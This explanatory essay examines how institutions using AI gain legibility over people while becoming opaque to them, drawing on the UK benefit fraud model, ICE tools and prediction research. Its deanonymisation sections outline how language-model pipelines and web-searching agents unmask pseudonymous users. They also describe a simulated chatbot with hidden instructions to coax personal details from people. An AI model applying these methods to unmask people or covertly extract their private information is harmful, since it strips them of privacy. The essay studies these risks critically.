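# Asymmetric legibility between AI overseers and the people they oversee

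## What does it mean for people and institutions to be legible to each other?

Legibility is how well one party can observe, model and act on another. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word to describe how states came to know their populations through surnames, censuses and land surveys. Legibility is asymmetric when an institution can model a person far better than the person can model the institution. The idea has drawn new attention because benefit agencies, visa offices, employers and police forces now use AI systems to monitor people, score them or make decisions about them. An AI overseer is one of these systems together with the institution that runs it.

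Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, illustrates legibility in both directions. New claimants wait for their first payment, so many ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, for an advance. Since 2021, a machine-learning model has given those requests a risk score that helps determine whom staff will check.

According to DWP's *Personal information charter*, the department may process a person's financial details, employment details, health, ethnic origin, trade union membership and biometric data. It may exchange information with employers, banks, credit reference agencies, landlords, energy suppliers and internet providers, and it processes data about other people in a claimant's household. The charter covers everything the department might process about anybody, not the contents of one person's file. The fraud model uses less.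 DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record published in December 2025, lists the model's input as live data from the Universal Credit claim.

The claimant can ask for a free copy of their own data. They can also learn from that record that the model is a supervised binary classifier (a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into two classes), that it outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent, and that a member of staff reviews each request it marks as high risk. DWP has also published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), in which it reports "minimal concerns" of discrimination and promises to retrain the model. But Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields of the record where the department withheld details because it believes they could help people defraud it. These details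 include the model's architecture, its training data, how often it runs and its name.

A claimant who phones the official reviewing their request won't learn why it was selected, because the official doesn't know. DWP doesn't tell officials which requests the model picked, and it mixes in control-group requests so that officials don't start out suspicious. This probably protects the claimant, which suggests that not all opacity is harmful.

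### Two claims, not one

People often state two claims as a single thesis: AI makes us transparent to institutions, and it makes institutions opaque to us.

1. Institutions that use AI see people better than they used to.
2. People see institutions that use AI worse than they used to.

Institutions could get better at understanding people without becoming harder for people to understand, and the reverse is also possible. A tax office might match every payslip and bank account by machine and still publish the formula for the bill. A council might replace a published points system with a bought-in model that predicts no better, which would make its decisions harder for residents to understand without improving its understanding of them.

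Both claims describe a change, so they need a baseline. DWP used to require every claimant to attend an appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. This took up everyone's time, but everyone knew the check existed. Most applicants now skip it. Big Brother Watch, which took DWP to a tribunal over its secrecy, reports in *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* that it could not establish whether the rest ever learn that a machine picked them.

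The gap can also widen while both sides learn more about each other. By Trendall's count, British public bodies had published 125 records of their algorithmic tools by April 2026, 116 of them since the start of 2025. On paper, this has made the government more legible. Meanwhile, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that DWP has begun testing another model, this one to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.

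### Surnames and land surveys

Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. A given name was enough among neighbours, who added a trade or a father's name where two people shared one. These names were of little use to an outsider with a tax roll. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott describes how Florence tried in 1427 to record the name, wealth, residence, land and age of its inhabitants. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames were less common farther from the officials who wanted them. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood what it was for and stalled.

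Land posed a similar problem. *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) describes Russian villages where a household might farm ten or fifteen scattered strips, which gave it a share of every kind of soil. The village reshuffled the strips as families grew or shrank. Villagers found this simple, but a tax official could not work out who owed what. The state responded with the cadastral map, a survey that ties each numbered plot to one owner who must pay its tax.

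Such a map works by leaving things out. A wheat field might also supply bedding straw, rabbits and mushrooms, but officials ignored these because they complicated the formula. The map could also be wrong. Some Russian peasants consolidated their strips on paper but went on farming the old ones. When the tsarist government requisitioned grain in the First World War, it knew so little about real holdings that it ruined some farmers while others hoarded.

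Legibility can help people as well as control them. Scott gives the example of a driver bleeding after a crash on "the Durham Road" in Connecticut. Several towns there have a road of that name, so the ambulance needs to be told "Route 77". He points out that delivering a disability benefit and watching political enemies both require some way of finding the right person. Illegibility also benefited some people. French lords who could not openly raise feudal dues instead enlarged the baskets used to measure them. By one estimate that Scott cites, the bushel used for the main rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Commoners petitioned the king for uniform measures. In his reply to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state that cannot see society cannot protect anyone from "roving bandits or local notables".

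Scott also noticed the other half of the asymmetry. Administrators could easily understand the new land system, but it baffled villagers, who now faced title deeds, fees and land offices. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks who understood the French paperwork sometimes became landlords over whole villages of farmers who thought they had opened free common land. So long before AI, institutions became harder for people to understand even as they got better at reading people. Crooked Timber (2026) connects this with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of opacity, in which a process is opaque to a person who cannot fully know its relevant workings. On this account, bureaucracies create new opacity of this kind and then need specialists and auditors to keep track of their own procedures.

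### Who is opaque to whom

In *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, Alston and Carugati define three terms that make Scott's vocabulary more precise. Legibility is what the state "can reliably observe and act upon". Privacy is the protected sphere in which people act outside the state's full view. Opacity is how much non-visibility people actually have in a given society at a given time. They treat privacy and legibility as two ends of a line and opacity as a society's position on it. A country with weak privacy law and widespread encryption could be as opaque as one with strong privacy law and little encryption.

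Some writers use "opacity" only for what the state cannot see about its citizens. Writers on AI mostly use it the other way, for models and agencies that people cannot see into. The word is nearly useless unless a writer specifies who is opaque to whom.

Alston and Carugati also explain why the point might move. New surveillance tools appear suddenly, and institutions are slow to correct their use. The bulk collection of American telephone records was running by 2006 and became public in 2013, but legislation did not limit it until 2015, and even then left the records already gathered in place. In their account, courts and legislatures err in both directions, but an excess of privacy is easy to undo, while collected data tends to be kept. Even an unbiased system of correction would therefore drift toward legibility. If O(t) is the level of opacity at time t, this drift means that dO/dt <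 0. If new tools come faster and faster, the decline speeds up, so d²O/dt² < 0. What Alston and Carugati call the constitutional problem begins when that acceleration outpaces the institutions meant to correct it.

The symbols restate the argument without testing it, and opacity has no agreed unit of measurement. Proposed increases in legibility also may not happen. In *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, Lynch (2026) relayed reports that the Chancellor had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit.

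The situation described in the first claim above could bring about the one described in the second. Tools that show the state more about its citizens are often proprietary software, with secrecy around the vendor. That makes the state's practices harder to dispute, so the next tool meets less resistance.

### The tower and the missing rule

Surveillance scholars have studied the same imbalance from the perspective of the people being watched. In the 1780s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a circular prison in which an inspector in a central tower could see into every cell but no prisoner could see the inspector. Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) used the panopticon to explain modern power in general, arguing that people who can never tell whether they are being watched begin to police themselves. Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson argued in 2000 that the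 single tower had given way to a "surveillant assemblage" of many separate systems, whose fragments of data combine into a double of the person. Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) compares the imbalance to a one-way mirror, with firms and agencies learning about people while the law helps them keep their own methods secret. Shoshana Zuboff calls the gap between what people can know and what companies can know about them "epistemic inequality". *Rise of the algopticon* (Bax, 2025) adds a model built around prediction and automation.

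The panopticon fits the Universal Credit case badly in one respect. The only thing Bentham's prisoner didn't know was whether the inspector was watching, since he could know the rules of the prison. Someone applying for an advance can be fairly sure that DWP is watching but doesn't know the rule it applies.

*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) is the best guide to that missing rule. Scott used "high modernism" to mean official confidence in standard categories and grand plans. Farrell and Fourcade use "high-tech modernism" to mean the machine classification that now partly replaces high modernism and partly builds on it.

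Bureaucracies and learning algorithms both sort people into categories. A bureaucracy tends to use a few broad ones that people recognise, such as "married" or "female". A learning algorithm can build thousands of narrow ones from people's behaviour and redraw them as data comes in. Netflix, for example, places each viewer in one of more than two thousand "microcommunities", and what the viewer watches next can change their placement or even the set of microcommunities. Many of these categories don't match anything people would call a group.

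One argument for why mutual legibility matters draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who observed that people react to the labels institutions put on them. They grow into a label, reject it, or dispute its boundary, and officials may then change the category. People can do this only if they know the label exists. When France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, peasants built with fewer openings, which harmed rural health for more than a century. They could respond to the tax only because anyone could see what the assessor was counting.

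Farrell and Fourcade's main case is American credit. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or marital status, and they redlined (refused to serve) poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods. Anyone with the map could see the redlining. Once the law forbade that kind of discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, and later to machine learning on weak signals such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. People whose phones run low can't organise the way residents of a redlined district can, because they don't know they have anything in common.

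The contrast is slightly overstated. Redlining was visible but still lasted for decades, and Farrell and Fourcade grant that even democratic governments often ignored complaints they could hear. The constant reshuffling of categories they describe also fits streaming and advertising better than it fits a benefits office. DWP's model has two classes, high risk and not, which stay the same even though the department retrains the model when performance falls or a fairness check finds disparities. Claimants cannot see the threshold between the classes or which features of a claim put someone over it.

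### From a gap in knowledge to a gap in power

Two terms describe what people can do about a system they cannot see into. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand the reasons for it, dispute it and have it changed. Collective oversight is many people scrutinizing an institution together, through the press, courts, unions, legislatures or shared evidence.

An institution can let people contest its decisions while showing them little of how it makes them. Someone whom DWP refuses an advance can appeal in the ordinary way, though the department offers no separate process for challenging the model's part in the refusal. Trendall reports that DWP's most senior official told a parliamentary committee that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million. No single appeal would have uncovered those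 totals. An overseer that can inspect the model may also be unable to share what it learns. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, asked whether the model used nationality. DWP showed it classified material that reassured it, but the IMA had to leave the detail out of its public summary, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The model is now somewhat legible to the IMA, but claimants have to rely on the IMA's word.

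Knowledge gives an agency little power over a person unless it also has the authority to act on it, for example by stopping a payment. With that authority, the better informed side can anticipate requests and select among many cases. DWP scores a request before any money moves, so the applicant is always responding to a step the department has already taken. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of people the Advances model profiled in one year at around a million, and each of them sees only their own case. From one case, a claimant can't distinguish a pattern in the department's selections from bad luck. Some claimants are selected by chance for a control group, so even one who rightly suspects a pattern may be wrong about their own case.

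An institution can also withhold information, and if one ground for doing so is rejected, it can choose another. DWP at first refused to release information about its AI tools under an exemption for material that it planned to publish later. The Information Commissioner rejected that ground in September 2025, in ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025). The record on the Advances model appeared in December with 17 gaps, made under a different exemption, for the prevention of crime.

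The measured effects of this one model look small so far. Its 7,000 rejections came over a period in which a single year saw 1.4 million advances, and when staff approved a flagged request, the median extra wait was a day. Alston and Carugati would answer that we shouldn't judge the model by its effects. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree whenever someone else has an arbitrary capacity to interfere with them, even if it is never used. That argument has force, but it depends on what counts as "arbitrary". Every tax office can audit people at will, yet few taxpayers feel dominated when they can learn the grounds for an audit and get mistakes reversed. A small model with hidden grounds may be worse in this respect than a large one with open grounds. The worry grows if many institutions work this way at once, which some writers fear is one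 way humans could gradually lose influence.

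## What can institutions now find out about a person that they could not before?

Institutions have long had access to more material about people than they had time to read. Someone's address might be in a police report, their illness in a letter to a benefits office, and their politics on a public forum under a made-up name. An official could put these together in a few days, but no agency could do that for each of a million people. Because reading took so much time, most people had some privacy that no law had granted them, which privacy researchers call practical obscurity.

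Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, reduce the work of identifying people, which here means finding out who someone is or what is already true of them. LLMs extract facts from free text, so that an address mentioned in a warrant can be entered in a database. They link records by judging whether two accounts or files describe the same person. They also infer traits that nobody wrote down, such as where someone lives. Identifying a person does not necessarily help an institution predict what that person will do.

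### Inferring what nobody wrote down

In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 placed the writer of a comment in Melbourne because they complained of always getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn" at a junction on their commute, a manoeuvre the city's drivers are known for. Staab, Vero and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling 520 public Reddit profiles by hand for eight traits, including age, income and place of birth, then asked nine language models to infer the same traits. The best results matched the human label on the first guess about 85% of the time, and within three guesses about 95%. The models did this at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelling and 240 times the speed.

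The labellers inferred the "right" answers from the posts, so the 85% measures agreement with a careful human reader, not accuracy about the posters' lives. The labellers could also look things up online and see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the text. A patient stranger could always have spotted clues like the hook turn, so the change in 2023 was mostly a lower price.

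Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to steer a friendly conversation towards answers that reveal personal information. No real users took part, but any institution that uses a chatbot to deal with the public could use the same design.

### From a pseudonym to a name

Researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can single a person out. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to identify 87% of Americans uniquely. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their attack needed structured tables of ratings and dates, so it could not be applied directly to text such as a forum history. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), such attacks were also rare because they took expertise, custom engineering and a lot of labour.

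Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much of that barrier remains. In outline, a language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, and a search finds the accounts with the most similar summaries. A stronger model then compares the closest few and either picks one or abstains. The system ranks its picks by confidence.

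They report results as recall and precision. Suppose 100 people each have a matching account in a pool. The attack guesses an account for 60 people, gets 54 right, and makes no guess for the other 40. Its recall, the share of all 100 people it matched correctly, is 54%. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were correct, is 90%. An attacker can usually raise precision by guessing only when confident, which lowers recall.

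Lermen and colleagues built three test sets in which they already knew the matches, because testing this on people who want to stay anonymous would be unethical and nobody could check the answers. The first used people who had linked to their LinkedIn page from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then tried to recover the connection. The second separated Reddit users' activity in a large film forum from their activity in five smaller ones. The third split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later half, a year apart, and treated the halves as two accounts.

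| Test | People to match | Accounts in the pool | LLM recall at 90% precision | LLM recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | about 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit history split in time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

The main result is recall of up to 68% at 90% precision, compared with near 0% for the best method without an LLM. The 68% matches the result of the LinkedIn test with a pool of 1,000 accounts. With all 89,000 accounts, recall falls to 55%, a fairly small drop for a pool 89 times as large. Extrapolating beyond the data to a million accounts gives an estimate of about 45%.

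In the film forum test, users who revealed less were harder to identify. The system could use only their opinions of films, and nearly half of them had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, it found 3% of those users, but 48% of the users who had mentioned ten or more.

The "near 0%" figure is slightly unfair to the older method, which its inventors built for ratings, not conversation. On the LinkedIn test, it ranked the right account first for 5% of people. But it could not separate its correct guesses from its wrong ones, so its recall collapsed when the researchers required high precision. The comparison shows that LLMs can use a kind of material that earlier attacks barely could.

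In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, with direct identifiers removed, and let it search the open web. The agent named 226 of them correctly and gave the wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost $1–4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. At that price, an institution could run a search on a million people for $1–4 million.

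### What the test sets leave out

People who post their LinkedIn page on a forum aren't trying to hide, so they probably reveal more in their comments than someone who opened an account to write about an illness or an employer, even after a researcher removes the obvious clues. Both halves of a split history come from one account, while a person with a secret second account may write about other things there. The researchers also kept only users with at least 200 comments over three years or more. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons, but they argue that precision should hold up better on ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about them.

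That argument is weaker when most of the people an institution looks for have no account in the pool at all. In the main tests everybody had one. A benefits agency searching a forum for its own claimants would mostly be looking for people who never posted there, and each of them is a chance to name the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues give the formula:

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here R is recall, and π is the share of people who have an account in the pool. M is the share of those people whom the attack matches to the wrong account. F is the share of people with no account in the pool whom it matches to one.

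They estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, a version of the attack would still reach about 9% recall at 90% precision. That requires F, the rate at which the attack names an account for someone who has no match, to be no more than about one in a million. But the test included only 5,000 people without a match, which is far too few to measure so low a rate. If the attack wrongly named an account for just one of them, precision under the same formula would be about 4%. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how the attack performs when the target probably isn't in the pool being searched, though it provides a lot about searches where the target probably is.

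### Interviews with the names taken out

A better guide to ordinary people comes from 1,250 interviews in which participants told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. Anthropic, an AI company, published the interviews after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues took the 33 scientists who had described their past research and judged that their agent correctly named nine. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran a similar search on the whole collection and found matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. They counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, but neither team could check its matches against the participants' real identities. The drop from 27% to 3.4% comes largely from the choice of people, since a scientist who describes a project has often published a paper about it.

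Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that they would know the correct identity behind each one. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. Professors were much easier to identify than actors, with average recall of 51% versus 6% when only confident guesses were counted. Wen and Li warn against treating these figures as estimates for the general population, since everyone in the sample had a public presence online. A warehouse worker who has never appeared on a web page would probably be harder to identify than either group, at least until an institution adds its own records.

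Part of the models' success came from memory. Even without web access, three models that anyone can download named 15–28% of the interviewees. Memory may also have contributed to the earlier Reddit and Hacker News results, since the models there could have seen some of the posts in training.

Redaction offers only limited protection. Wen and Li used a standard tool to mask names and places in 143 interviews that at least one model had already de-anonymized. At least one model could still de-anonymize 85% of them, because a job, a project and a span of years can together identify a person without a name. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, likewise found that even the best redaction tools are far from perfect, particularly when indirect details identify a person.

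Telling the models to protect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. An institution that runs its own model can also leave the instruction out. Officials may even unmask people without setting out to. Wen and Li describe *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* as showing that models can work out identities during harmless-looking analysis.

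### What agencies actually use

No government took part in those experiments, and agencies often use much less than the technology allows. The fraud model for Universal Credit advances, for instance, doesn't use forum posts.

American immigration enforcement is further along, and it is unusually well documented because federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI systems. Since June 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that detains and deports people, has used ELITE, a tool it bought from the data-analysis company Palantir. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the tool uses language models to pull addresses from rap sheets and warrants, which officers otherwise had to read themselves. Officers then review the resulting leads and decide which to act on.

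This extraction step becomes more powerful when the data is linked to other records. 404 Media, drawing on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony, reports that ELITE also receives addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and that ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* adds that the tool relies on "confidence scores", which raises the question of whether a probability can justify an arrest.

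DHS has ruled that ELITE is not a "high-impact" system and so doesn't need the extra safeguards that label brings. DHS reasons that the tool outputs only addresses, which are not the main basis for any decision about a person. That is partly fair, since officers do check the leads, but the addresses determine whose homes they visit. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 active DHS systems that were presumed high-impact until officials decided otherwise, compared with 51 that kept the label.

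Two other ICE systems process material that once needed a person's attention. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a language model that writes a short summary of each tip the public submits online. Mobile Fortify, a phone app in use since May 2025, lets agents compare someone's face or fingerprints with government records on the spot. DHS classes the app as high-impact, but FedScoop found that in January 2026 ICE had still not finished assessing its effects or set up a way for people to appeal its results.

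It is harder to say whether any agency identifies the people behind anonymous accounts. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) lists "Open Source and Social Media Analysis" among DHS's systems. That label could cover anything from a keyword search to the kind of matching that Lermen and colleagues tested.

### Pooled records and bought data

Agencies can also pool their records without any advanced AI. In July 2025, under an agreement with ICE, the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began processing requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people whom ICE suspected of living in the country unlawfully. Congress had restricted such sharing after the Watergate scandal, and ICE had to supply a taxpayer's address before it could receive any information. Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with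 immigration authorities, court rules*, reports that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode.

A judge blocked the policy in November 2025, after the IRS had given ICE 47,289 records. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the block in September 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". Because the barrier between the two agencies was legal, a court could restore it, but by then the IRS had already shared tens of thousands of addresses.

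A government that can't lawfully demand data can sometimes buy it. Phones, cars and shops produce detailed records of daily life, which companies collect and sell. Alston and Carugati argue that governments increasingly buy data to get around the limits courts and legislatures place on surveillance, because those limits date from an era of physical searches and wiretaps. NDTV's *How ICE Agents Are Using AI-Powered Tools To Track Protesters, Suspects* reports that ICE has used its larger budget to buy phone-location tools, spyware and biometric tracking. These purchases show what ICE wanted to be able to do, but not whom it has tracked, how often, or whether the tools work as the sellers promise.

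### Finding people who are owed help

The same abilities could do people a lot of good, because a state has to find people before it can help them. An agency that links tax and benefit records could find households that qualify for a payment but have never claimed it. A model that reads old case files could spare a disabled person from proving the same condition again. ICE's tip summaries also help staff get to urgent reports sooner.

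Mistakes also do much less harm in outreach than in enforcement. If an agency writes to 100 households about an unclaimed benefit and ten don't qualify, it has wasted some postage and raised a few false hopes. If officers go to 100 addresses and ten are wrong, they have turned up at the homes of ten people they weren't looking for. So a level of precision good enough for finding people to help may be unacceptable for finding people to arrest.

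The same record can be used to help a person and to enforce the law against them. Someone who signs up for public health coverage gives the government an address, and ICE's targeting tool receives addresses from the health department. People who learn of this have a reason to stay out of government records, including some who are entitled to the help. An agency that lets others use its records for enforcement may then find it harder to reach the people it exists to serve.

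## Does knowing more about people let institutions predict them?

Several large tests published in 2026 suggest that collecting more data about someone usually doesn't produce a good model of them, although people who fear surveillance and people who sell it often assume that enough data will. An agency may know a claimant's address, income, household and work history without knowing what the claimant will do next. It can find an address if it searches hard enough, because the address already exists, but no record shows whether a tenant will fall behind on the rent next year.

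### Fifteen thousand facts about a childhood

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, collecting data on their families at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. It deliberately included many unmarried parents, so the sample somewhat resembles the people social services deal with. In a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used the data up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best entries only modestly beat a regression on four variables that an expert had picked.

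In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes, from household income to whether a teenager had ever taken honours courses. They had over 15,000 features (variables a model can use) and trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a lucky fit would not inflate the score.

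Their score, R², compares a model's errors with the errors from guessing the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is person i's outcome, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction of it, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, a model that only matches guessing the average for everyone scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The median across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of them, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent (0.63), the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

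Cantrell and colleagues also built a deliberately crude benchmark, a regression on the single feature most closely associated with each outcome. The best of the thousands of models typically beat its R² by 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. For height, the gain was about 0.3 over a benchmark that used only the child's sex. When the researchers added height percentile at age 9, those two facts predicted height as well as the winning model did.

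A benefits agency might predict more accurately than this analysis did, because it often predicts weeks or months ahead instead of six years and may have far more cases to learn from than roughly 2,100 families. Cantrell and colleagues also used standard methods and left out some newer ones. But an agency usually knows less about each person, and its model has to keep working after circumstances change.

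### Who will have a child?

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that tested whether more people and newer methods would help. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18–45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. They all began with a survey that had known outcomes for 1,382 people. A smaller group then worked with government registers of taxes, jobs, benefits, housing and family ties, which covered the whole target population of about 6 million in detail that few states can match.

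In the register data, 15% of people had a child, so a program that answered "no" for everyone would be right 85% of the time but identify none of the new parents. The contest therefore used the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of new parents the model identified) with precision (the share of the people it predicted would have a child who did).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

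F1 is high only when recall and precision are both high. The best register model had 64% recall and 55% precision, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had 66% recall and 91% precision, for an F1 of 0.76.

That comparison favors the survey model, because births were more common in its sample and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, about level with the register model's. It is still surprising that a model trained on about a thousand people did about as well as one trained on 4 million.

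The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A formula using only that answer scored 0.64 before the adjustment, and most of the survey models in the contest did not beat it. The registers did not record these intentions. Adding people to the register data beyond about 100,000 made little difference.

Sivak and colleagues then estimated how much of the remaining error came from chance. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intentions affected who tried for a child, and people never changed their minds. Chance still determined how soon people conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model given all three facts about everyone reached an F1 of 0.88–0.96 on the simulated register population and 0.86–0.94 on the simulated survey population. The score within each range depends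 on how many births result from failed contraception.

The real models fell well short of that ceiling, so better data or methods could still improve them. But the ceiling is probably too high, since real people also break up, lose jobs and change their plans. On the other hand, some of what the simulation treats as luck might be predictable from genes or health records, which would raise the ceiling.

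Newer methods didn't improve predictions from the Dutch registers. A language model trained on life histories and a similar system built for sequences of life events both scored 0.57, slightly below an established method based on decision trees.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Germany. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people as sequences of events and tuned a language model on them. Given part of a life, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best standard method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%.

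This is a large improvement, mostly in timing. But some of these events come in a predictable order, since the end of military service, for example, almost always follows its start. An agency that wants to know whether one person will default or commit fraud within a year has a problem more like the Dutch one.

### Imitating a named person

An institution could try to simulate a person instead of training a model for each outcome. It would use a digital twin, a language model that is given the person's answers or life story and told to respond as they would. If digital twins worked well, an agency could ask a claimant's twin any question without the claimant knowing.

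Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model and had it simulate each participant, creating a "twin" of that person. Both the twins and the participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants took it again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers. Normalised accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, so a score of 1 means that the twin matches the person's answers as well as the person does when retaking the survey. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, cite scores of 0.83 for twins built from interviews, 0.86 for twins that also had survey answers,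 and 0.74 for twins that had only demographic facts.

A score of 0.86 makes the twins sound more like copies than they are, because even a guess that uses no information about the individual scores well above zero. The revised version of the Park paper, which uses a newer model, gives the unnormalised figures. Twins given interviews and survey answers matched 72.8% of people's responses, and people matched 79.5% of their own. Guessing the most common answer to each question for everyone matched 59.3%, which would be a normalised accuracy of about 0.75.

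Even so, these twins captured a good deal about individuals. Their accuracy was about two thirds of the way from what guessing the most common answer would achieve to the consistency of people's own answers. They were much worse at predicting behaviour. In economic games played for real money, interview-based twins were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much weaker result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between the people's results and their twins' was 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

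Much of the difference comes from what each team measured. Suppose a survey asks people how much they love their children and how much they enjoy filling in tax forms. Almost everyone gives a high answer to the first and a low answer to the second. A twin that gives these typical answers will look accurate, and its answers will correlate with any one person's across the two questions, even if they don't distinguish that person from a neighbour. Park and colleagues originally calculated correlations this way, across questions for each person. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which shows whether twins can predict who would answer higher than whom. An agency choosing which claimants to check needs that kind of comparison.

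Peng and colleagues' results show how misleading accuracy scores can be. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their twins scored 0.748 with all the data, 0.746 with demographic facts alone and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629.

They also explain how twins' answers can correlate better with people's real answers without becoming more accurate. Two people with similar demographics might rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, an error of one point each. Twins built from all the data on each person might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the two people are now in the right order, which raises the correlation.

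Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that predicting that everyone would give the average answer beat the language model in all four datasets they examined. Park's data weren't among them, and Park's twins beat a comparable guess. In a dataset where participants answered the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues found that 61% of the variation in how people departed from the average was stable, so fickleness doesn't fully explain the model's poor predictions. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins in that dataset recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

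Accuracy also depends on the questions asked. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from an existing German household survey and reached a correlation of up to 0.59, three times Peng's average. They tested the twins on questions drawn at random from the same survey, so when a question was about someone's job or housing, the twin's data often included related answers. An employer or insurer with years of survey answers might get similar results on familiar topics, but that wouldn't show that its twins could predict how someone would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

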